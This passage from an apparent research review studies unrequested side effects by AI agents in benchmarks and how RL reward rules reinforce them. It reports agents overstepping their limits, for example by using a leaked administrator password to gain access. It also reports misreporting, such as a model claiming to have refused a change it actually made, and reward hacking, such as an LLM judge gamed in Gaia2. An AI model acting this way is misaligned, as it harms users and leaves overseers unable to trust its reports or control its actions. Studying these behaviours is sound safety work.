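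Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly common but not certain, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. The design may also partly explain why no pair produced damage every time, although Khurdi points out that the opposite result was possible. More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks, from 7 of the 20 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models also differ in training, so capability may not be the only reason.

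### Extra edits that the verifier passed

In the task on which most models caused damage, an agent must reopen an incident and move a planned system change to its next stage. The change needs approval from a review board, but the database contains none, so the agent should reopen the incident and leave the change alone. EnterpriseOps-Gym's verifier for this task checks that the incident is open again and that the change is still at its original stage.

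The three held-out models caused damage in 20 of their 80 runs on this task, and the verifier passed 18 of those runs. In all 18, the agent didn't change the stage but edited something else, such as the change's description, its implementation plan or a note on the incident. The verifier has a negative check for the stage but none for these fields.

The verifier caught damaging runs much more reliably with the other models. Across the seven models Khurdi reports for this task, it passed 19 of 39 damaging runs, so it passed only 1 of 19 for the four models that were not held out. Those agents mostly moved the change to the next stage, and the verifier checks the stage. In the full released results, it passed all 21 damaging runs that left the stage alone and failed all 37 that changed it. The share of side effects a verifier misses can therefore vary greatly with the kind of mistake a model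 tends to make.

The 18 extra edits gained the agents nothing, because a run that only reopened the incident would also have passed. "Damage" may be too strong a word for some of them. Khurdi describes the harm in this task as bypassing a required approval, but in these runs the change never advanced, and a note explaining why it was on hold could be useful. Other side effects in the experiment were clearly harmful. In one run of a different task, a Mistral model reassigned 189 customer cases that the request didn't cover.

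### Duplicates when the agent can't tell whether a write worked

An agent that gets no reply to a write may send it again and create a duplicate. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents do this in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as posting announcements, charging customers and sending email. LIMBO injects faults into the agent's writes and keeps a ledger of every write that took effect, so a duplicate charge counts even if the agent refunds it later.

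Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. In the main experiment, the share of episodes with a duplicate depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service executes the write, but the reply never arrives | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service executes the write, but returns a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The agent gets a timeout, and the write takes effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% | 70% and 71% |
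| The network delivers one request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well when a reply was lost because they usually checked for the record before trying again. The weaker models checked less often. There were almost no duplicates when there was no fault.

The last row doesn't really measure agents' mistakes, because the agent sends one request, gets a normal confirmation and has no reason to suspect a duplicate record. A verifier that counted records would still fail the run.

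### Why checking first doesn't prevent late duplicates

The third row of the table covers late commits, where a service carries out a request after the agent has stopped waiting for it. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on LinkedIn, but the request timed out. Claude listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. Then the first request took effect, which left two identical posts.

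Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent's request times out and the agent then finds no new record. If the request was lost, the agent must resend it to complete the task. But the request may still be in progress, and then resending it creates a duplicate. The agent can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't choose the right action for each.

Suppose that when a request times out and is lost, the agent always completes the task within time T of the timeout, and that a new record can take up to λ to become visible. Then the agent will create a duplicate whenever the original request instead takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout.

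Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take. When requests always took 90 seconds, one rule was to wait two minutes after the original request, plus any known delay before new records appear, and then check. This completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. When requests took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of tasks, and an average episode took 50 minutes of simulated time.

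A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a write. The service carries out the first request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can safely retry. In LIMBO's standard version, only customer charges and posts on one social platform accept keys. When Li tested a version that accepts keys for every write that could create a duplicate, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice.

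Without any special instruction, agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or made up a new key for the retry. Sometimes the agent added "-retry1" to the old key, so the service treated the retry as a new request.

As at the help desk, a retry can help an agent that doesn't know whether its first request worked, but the duplicate doesn't help if the first request did work.

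LIMBO's rates apply only to episodes with a fault, and Li chose how often faults occur, so the rates don't show how often duplicates would appear in a training environment with reliable tools. They may also be too low for everyday instructions, because each LIMBO task ends with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an agent can resolve by checking.

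### Repeated payment requests in AppWorld

In AppWorld's archive of baseline runs from 2024, agents sometimes repeated a write even though no researcher had introduced a fault to provoke it. Abrich found that 249 of the archived runs created a payment request, and that 29 of these made the same call twice with identical contents. In 6 of the 29, the database ended up with two identical new requests, a kind of duplicate that some of AppWorld's tests miss. In the other 23, the second call may not have taken effect.

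All 29 runs with a repeated request failed, so none of the 89 passes in this archive was earned by repeating a request. In 9 of the 29, one of the failed tests required exactly one new payment request. The other 20 failed only for other reasons.

The 29 runs make up 18% of the 160 failed runs that created a payment request. Repeating the request may not have caused most of these failures, since an agent that has already lost track of the task may be more likely to repeat a call.

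The archive can't show how often agents would create a duplicate undetected in the tasks with faulty tests. It covers only AppWorld's two test sets, and the faulty tests belong to tasks reserved for training and development. The models in the archive are also more than two years old.

### Lost records in real database systems

An agent with direct access to a database can do much more harm than sending a duplicate request would. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran 9,468 trials in which agents sent commands to nine database systems holding an imaginary shop's data. They tested six small open models and built a hazard into most tasks, such as test data that an agent could confuse with the shop's live data. They marked every fiftieth live record as protected. After each trial, a program compared the data with its original state to find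 protected records that the agent had wrongly deleted or altered.

With the databases' default settings, the share of trials in which agents permanently lost protected records ranged from 0 of 432 on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Agents also destroyed protected records in 62 of the 432 Cassandra trials (about 14%), but Cassandra automatically saves a copy before a table is emptied or deleted, and those copies were enough to restore everything. The rate of permanent loss therefore depends on what the database can undo as well as on what the agent did.

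In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which is less serious because the original orders survived. In 154 of these trials, the user had told the agent to remove everything except five named tables, and the backup was not one of them. Those agents followed the instruction literally, so it is debatable whether the change was unrequested. In the other 61, the user had asked the agent to free up disk space. If only losses of original records are counted, the rates range from 0 on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey.

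Valkey's rate is higher partly because of how Kaya and colleagues arranged the data. Agents start in the live database and have to switch to the test database. In 23 trials, an agent that should have emptied the test database emptied the live one without switching.

In two situations, an unrequested or unauthorized action could have helped an agent pass a lenient verifier. In the first, a nightly report kept failing because five orders had negative totals, and the user asked the agent to make the report work. Agents deleted live orders in 19 of 612 trials without touching any protected ones. Deleting the five faulty orders would let the report run, so a verifier that checked only whether the report ran would reward the deletion.

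In a second experiment of 4,032 trials, Kaya and colleagues gave the agent a restricted account but left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The password appeared in the agent's results in 106 trials, and the agent used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the user had asked for a new field in the orders table. The agent's own account wasn't allowed to add the field, so the agent added it as an administrator. The final table matched the user's request, so a verifier would have to check the permissions or the login to detect the problem.

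All six models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. The team also develops a database tool, although it published its plan in advance and has released its records.

### What agents say about their own changes

Users could correct unrequested changes if agents reported them, but agents often don't. In Li's experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. Agents reported that the task was completed in 90% of them, and in 80% they also listed no uncertain operations. Often the agent could not have known about the duplicate. Its report is mistaken rather than dishonest when a late request takes effect after its final checks.

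Kaya and colleagues found fewer false reports but many missing ones. Of 739 trials with damage, at least 149 ended without a usable account of the damage. In 123 of those, the agent never wrote a report, almost always because it ran out of turns. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write omitted or denied the change.

Llama 3.3 70B gave the most misleading reports. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, it made the forbidden change but reported that it had refused. A grader that read only the conversation would have recorded 12 safe refusals. EnterpriseOps-Gym's verifier marked at least 11 of those 12 runs as failures because it checked the database. Training that rewarded refusals based on the conversation alone would give this behaviour full reward.

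Khurdi had expected to find this in models generally, but the claim failed a test set in advance. Among the held-out models, GPT-OSS 120B declared no refusal in its 12 damaging runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 declared one in 4.

### Whether these are mistakes or gaming

Most of the unrequested changes look like mistakes. The comment on the client's ticket, the edits to the description of a planned change and the repeated payment requests didn't help the agents pass. Many became rarer when the instructions were clearer. On 115 of SABench's tasks, its developers told three models to stop and ask before writing to outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorized writes fell by 52% to 71%, though the share of tasks completed also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Li's instruction to do everything exactly once had a similar effect on duplicates. These results fit carelessness better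 than a plan to exploit a verifier, although an agent with such a plan might also obey a clear instruction.

The figures can't show how often agents game verifiers, because none of these experiments varied what the agent stood to gain. Researchers could do this by giving the same agent the same help-desk task under two verifiers, one that only checks for the right ticket and one that also counts tickets, and telling it which one applies. If the agent opened extra tickets equally often under both, they would probably be mistakes. If it opened more when tickets weren't counted, it would be responding to the verifier.

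Low rates also don't rule out gaming. In most of these tasks, an agent that did the work properly would pass, so it had little reason to create extra records. The help-desk agent benefits from opening five tickets only when it can't find out which printer is broken. SABench's ambiguous requests come closest to that situation. In 38.8% of those runs, agents changed records without asking, even though they had been instructed to ask and guessing earned no extra reward. They may have misread the request, or they may have learned to guess in earlier training that rewarded it. SABench can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only what the agents did.

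## What training on these rewards does

Reinforcement learning makes attempts with above-average reward more common. How common a side effect becomes during training therefore depends on whether it helps the agent earn reward.

### Three reward rules built on the same tests

At least three recent methods train agents on 90 AppWorld tasks and compute rewards from the benchmark's tests. According to Abrich, three of these tasks come from the dinner template, whose tests don't detect a repeated payment request.

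The strictest rule belongs to CANOPY, a method that Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, used to reach the top of AppWorld's leaderboard in February 2026. If a task has M tests, and pass(uⱼ) is 1 when a run passes test uⱼ and 0 when it fails, the reward is

r = 1 if Σⱼ pass(uⱼ) = M, and 0 otherwise.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, give partial credit during training and require every test to pass only in the final evaluation. Their training reward is

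r = (1/M) Σⱼ pass(uⱼ).

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, combine the two ideas. They rerun the tests after each of the agent's turns and measure progress Φ, which is the fraction passed among the tests that fail at the start. Turn t earns c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with c = 0.5. A run of T turns scores

S = R + c(Φ_T − Φ₀),

where R is 1 for a complete success and 0 otherwise.

ProCredit's measure of progress leaves out most checks for side effects. For example, a check that no old payment request has changed passes before the agent acts, so it can affect only R.

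Suppose a task has eight tests, six for requested changes and two for side effects. The rules would reward these runs as follows:

| Run | CANOPY | Fraction of tests | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correct, plus a duplicate that no test counts | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All requested changes, plus an edit that one test catches | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Half the requested changes and nothing else | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
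| Does nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

When a test catches a side effect, the agent loses the whole reward under CANOPY, two thirds of it under ProCredit, and only an eighth when the reward is the fraction of tests passed. Pu and colleagues avoid partial credit because it may reward progress that leads the run in the wrong direction.

### Why training ignores an undetected duplicate

All three run scores depend only on test results. If a correct run and a run with a duplicate get the same result on every test, they get the same score.

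CANOPY then compares attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose an agent tries the dinner task eight times. Three runs are correct, one sends a duplicate request and four fail. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the duplicate run and the three correct ones each have an advantage of +1, and each failed run has −1. Training makes the duplicate run more likely, but no more so than each correct run.

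Training can make duplicate records more common even when duplicating earns no reward. If one in ten successful runs contains a duplicate both before and after training, raising the success rate from 30% to 90% increases successful runs with a duplicate from 3% to 9% of all runs.

ProCredit also gives each turn its own credit, based on the outcome and the progress still to come. After the last required request, no progress remains, so a turn that sends a duplicate gets the same credit as the turn in which the agent declares the task complete. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to skip the duplicate.

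The formulas support Abrich's point that the reward neither favors nor penalizes duplicates, but training might still change how often the agent makes them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training as a competition between types of solution. In their model, when several types are equally good, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If the same held for runs that a verifier can't tell apart, duplicates would take over only if they were common at the start, and would otherwise disappear. Their model treats each type as a separate option, though, whereas a language model that learns to repeat writes in one task may also do so in others.

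### When the side effect earns the reward

Training affects the five-ticket trick differently. Suppose an agent attempts the help-desk task 24 times and can't find out which of the five printers is broken. In 20 runs it opens one ticket for a random printer, and in the other four it opens a ticket for each printer. On average, four of the 20 guesses pass, and all four five-ticket runs pass, so the mean reward is 8/24 = 1/3.

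With a standard deviation of 0.47, a passing run has an advantage of +1.41 and a failing run has an advantage of −0.71. The runs that open five tickets all get +1.41, while the runs that guess average 0.2 × 1.41 − 0.8 × 0.71 = −0.28. Training therefore makes opening five tickets more common and guessing less common, until nearly every run opens five.

An exploit can have a large effect even if it appears only once. Pu and colleagues show that when one attempt out of n passes, its advantage is √(n − 1). In a group of 32 attempts, that is about 5.6, compared with −0.18 for each of the others.

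They use large groups because a group in which every attempt fails gives no training signal. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, a group of 8 contains both passes and fails only 34% of the time, but a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. Larger groups help agents learn hard tasks, but they also make training more likely to reinforce a rare exploit. The risk is greatest on tasks that an agent can't do properly, where the only passing run may be one that created a record for every candidate.

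### An exploit that an agent learned in Gaia2

*Gaia2*, Meta's benchmark of tasks in simulated smartphone apps, reports a case in which training did reinforce an exploit. Its verifier, the ARE Verifier, compares the agent's writes with the shortest list of writes that completes the task. It ignores reads, so the agent can look things up as often as it likes. The comparison has four steps:

1. Count how often the agent called each write tool, and fail the run if any count differs from the reference list.
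2. Sort the reference writes so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
3. Match each reference write to a different write by the agent. Values such as email ids must be identical, while a language model judges flexible text such as the body of an email.
4. Check that the agent made its writes in a permitted order and, where timing matters, at the right time.

The counts must agree and each reference write needs its own match, so a passing run can't contain an extra write. A second payment request or a change that the agent later reversed would fail at the first step.

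This strictness also fails some good runs. An agent fails if it enters a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it, because it has made too many writes. It also fails if it sends a message through the Chats app when the reference uses the Messages app.

The exploit of filling writes with complex code appeared in search tasks, where the only write is the final message to the user. In one example, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. Its message contained a long template of conditional statements instead of a name, and the language model judging the text passed it.

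Counting writes couldn't catch this, because the agent had made exactly one write with the right tool. The developers added another language-model check, the same for every task, that judges the style of the message. They report that this stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments and prevented further reward hacking.

The task asked for a message and the agent changed nothing else, so the message is not a side effect. The case therefore shows that an agent can learn in training to exploit a verifier through a write the task asked for, but not that it will learn to find a missing check on other records. The strict count may even have led the agent to exploit the judge, by leaving text as the easiest target.

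It also shows the limits of testing a verifier on ordinary runs. On 450 human-labeled runs, 99% of the ARE Verifier's passes were correct, and it passed 95% of the successful runs. For a language model that judged the whole run at once, the figures were 53% and 83%. But the agents in these runs were attempting the benchmark and had not learned over thousands of attempts what the verifier accepts.

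### Random verifier errors

Most theory about faulty verifiers assumes that errors occur at random. In Rad and colleagues' model, a verifier passes a good solution with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a bad one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). What matters is the difference,

J = TPR − FPR.

If p is the share of bad solutions, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then p changes at the rate

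dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Training eliminates bad solutions when J is positive and makes them dominant when J is negative. When J is 0, the reward favors neither good nor bad solutions. As long as J is positive, reward errors slow training but don't change its final result. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial reward errors and found that the outcome reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

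*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation makes up for random errors, using two small models and school mathematics problems. The accuracy gap persisted even with many more attempts per problem, which counts against the optimistic prediction, although the theory assumes unlimited training rather than just more attempts per problem.

If the verifier's error rates are known, its reward r (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) can be corrected. Let a be the chance that the verifier passes a bad run and b the chance that it fails a good one. Then (r − a)/(1 − a − b) averages 1 for good runs and 0 for bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that also gives the right reward on average. Correcting the reward this way wouldn't help with duplicates,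 because a correct run and its duplicate have the same r and therefore the same corrected reward.

Unlike random errors, missed side effects can become a larger share of faulty runs during training. Suppose 95% of the faulty runs at the help desk open a ticket for the wrong printer, which the existence check always rejects, and 5% open all five tickets, which it always accepts. If every correct run passes, J is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which looks excellent. But training gradually removes the wrong-printer runs. Once all the remaining faulty runs open five tickets, FPR is 1 and J is 0.

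### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two small models on sums with decimals and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier. Without added errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Verifier's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fails correct answers in a common format | Delay, then nearly full accuracy |
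| Fails correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Passes wrong answers that are close enough | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

The models could learn to avoid being wrongly failed. When the verifier marked English answers as failures, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that misled the language detector.

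Passing wrong answers did lasting damage because the models learned to produce the kinds of wrong answers that passed. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. Nearly all attempts then got the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, whereas a model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average true advantage of answers that contain a trigger. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average usually led to a plateau.

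The initial error rate predicted the training outcome poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer passes fewer wrong answers at first than accepting them on both sides, because it covers half the range. Yet it led to worse training results, probably because the reward pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

These results suggest that a help desk agent that learns to open five tickets would at least plateau. Once every run passes, training no longer rewards a better search for the broken printer, and the agent may lose the skill if searching only uses up turns. This extrapolates from arithmetic, where a wrong answer damages no records.

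Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with a correct answer. That wouldn't work for surplus tickets if the better verifier counted them, because a run that opened five tickets would fail the count.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrongful passes that occur naturally in test suites instead of adding artificial ones. It estimates a gap of about 1 to 3.5 percentage points for affected tasks, depending on how "affected" is defined. The effect is statistically clear under some definitions but not others.

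Larger losses are possible in agent tasks. Abrich cites an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2027 conference, *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, in which making half the training verifiers too lenient reduced true capability by 7 points. Abrich doesn't specify what those verifiers let through, so it's unclear whether side effects caused the loss.

None of these experiments measures side effects directly. Only the analysis of AppWorld's rewards does, and it is based on the formulas, not on a training run. Abrich knows of no training study of side-effect loopholes and proposes one. It would train one agent on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired tests, with the same amount of compute, and count duplicates throughout.

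### Three ways to put side effects into the reward

A verifier can use the unexplained changes it detects in several ways. Let r be 1 if the agent made the requested changes and 0 otherwise, and let u be the number of unexplained changes.

- A gate pays r only if u = 0, as in Agent-Diff.
- A penalty pays r − λu, where λ is the cost of each unexplained change. Abrich suggests adding such a term, as in the older work on side effects.
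- A filter removes runs with u > 0 from the training data, so training neither rewards nor punishes them.

#### A penalty that is too small

Suppose a careful search finds the broken printer nine times out of ten and otherwise leads the agent to open one ticket for the wrong printer. The expected reward for searching is 0.9 − 0.1λ. Opening tickets for all five printers always succeeds but creates four unexplained tickets, so it earns 1 − 4λ. A random guess earns 0.2 − 0.8λ on average.

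| Penalty per change | Careful search | One guess | All five tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.898 | 0.184 | 0.920 |
| 0.05 | 0.895 | 0.160 | 0.800 |
| 0.30 | 0.870 | −0.040 | −0.200 |

With a penalty of 0.02, opening five tickets is still the best strategy. With a penalty of 0.05, searching is better, but an agent that can't search does far better by opening five tickets than by guessing or doing nothing. ERP-Bench deducts a similar amount, 2.5 points out of 100, for altering an unrelated supplier.

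For an agent that can't search, the necessary penalty depends on the number of candidates. If it opens k tickets for N equally likely printers, it expects to earn

k/N − λ(k − k/N) = (k/N)(1 − λ(N − 1)).

The expected reward rises with k whenever λ is below 1/(N − 1), so the agent maximizes it by opening every ticket. With five printers the threshold is 0.25, but with two it is 1, as much as the reward for the whole task. A fixed penalty that works for five printers can therefore be too small for two matching emails.

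The gate removes the reward for opening five tickets regardless of N. But guessing still gets a reward of 0.2 on average, while admitting that the search failed gets nothing. To discourage guessing, the reward for a wrong ticket has to be lower than the reward for an honest report.

#### A gate that is too strict

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are faulty. The existence check passes all 60 correct runs and 10 faulty ones in which the agent opened extra tickets. A strict gate fails those 10, but it also fails 15 correct runs because the agent added a helpful comment that the task's author hadn't listed.

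The existence check has J = 60/60 − 10/40 = 0.75, and the gate has the same score, J = 45/60 − 0/40 = 0.75. The results of Egashira and colleagues favor the gate because an agent can learn to leave out comments, but users then lose those comments.

An agent can't learn to avoid a change that it doesn't control. If every correct run of a task triggers a notification missing from the author's list, the gate fails them all and the agent learns nothing useful from the task. If the gate fails only some correct runs, training slows down, especially on hard tasks. With a 5% success rate, a group of 32 attempts contains both passes and fails 81% of the time. If the gate wrongly fails a quarter of the successes, the pass rate drops to 3.75% and only 71% of groups contain both.

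*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in web environments written by a language model could be solved within the allowed number of steps. Agents trained in these environments learned poorly because many of their failures were caused by flaws in the environments. Checking the environments before training improved the results.

#### What a filter leaves out

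Filters suit imitation training, where a model learns only from selected runs. Szot and colleagues kept the first passing run from up to four attempts at each task. If each attempt passes with probability 0.5 and a fifth of passing runs contain a side effect, 94% of tasks yield an example without a side-effect filter, but a fifth of those examples are faulty. Each attempt has a 0.4 chance of passing without a side effect, so requiring a clean run leaves 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of tasks with an example and removes the faulty examples that the check can detect. The tasks lost will tend to be the hard ones.

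In reinforcement learning, filtering out runs with side effects can remove the comparison that would teach the agent to avoid them. For example, if eight runs all make the requested changes but four also cause one side effect each, filtering leaves four runs with equal rewards, so the agent isn't updated. With the gate, the clean runs have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1.

A penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as the gate in this group. The rewards are 1 and 0.9, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 again gives advantages of +1 and −1. But if two of the runs with side effects had instead failed and changed nothing, the other two would have an advantage of about +0.42, so training would encourage them. A small penalty is strong when nearly every run succeeds and weak when many fail. Methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, including the one behind Petrenko and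 colleagues' best AppWorld scores, keep the penalty small in both cases.

A gate is the safest default for changes that are clearly wrong, such as surplus tickets or deleted reports. A small penalty suits extras of doubtful value, such as comments. Filtering out the run is fairer when the environment caused the change, such as when a network delivered one request twice. Pu and colleagues already exclude runs affected by faults in the software that serves the model. Before training with a gate, developers should test it on a varied sample of correct runs, not just the reference solution, to see how many good alternatives it rejects.
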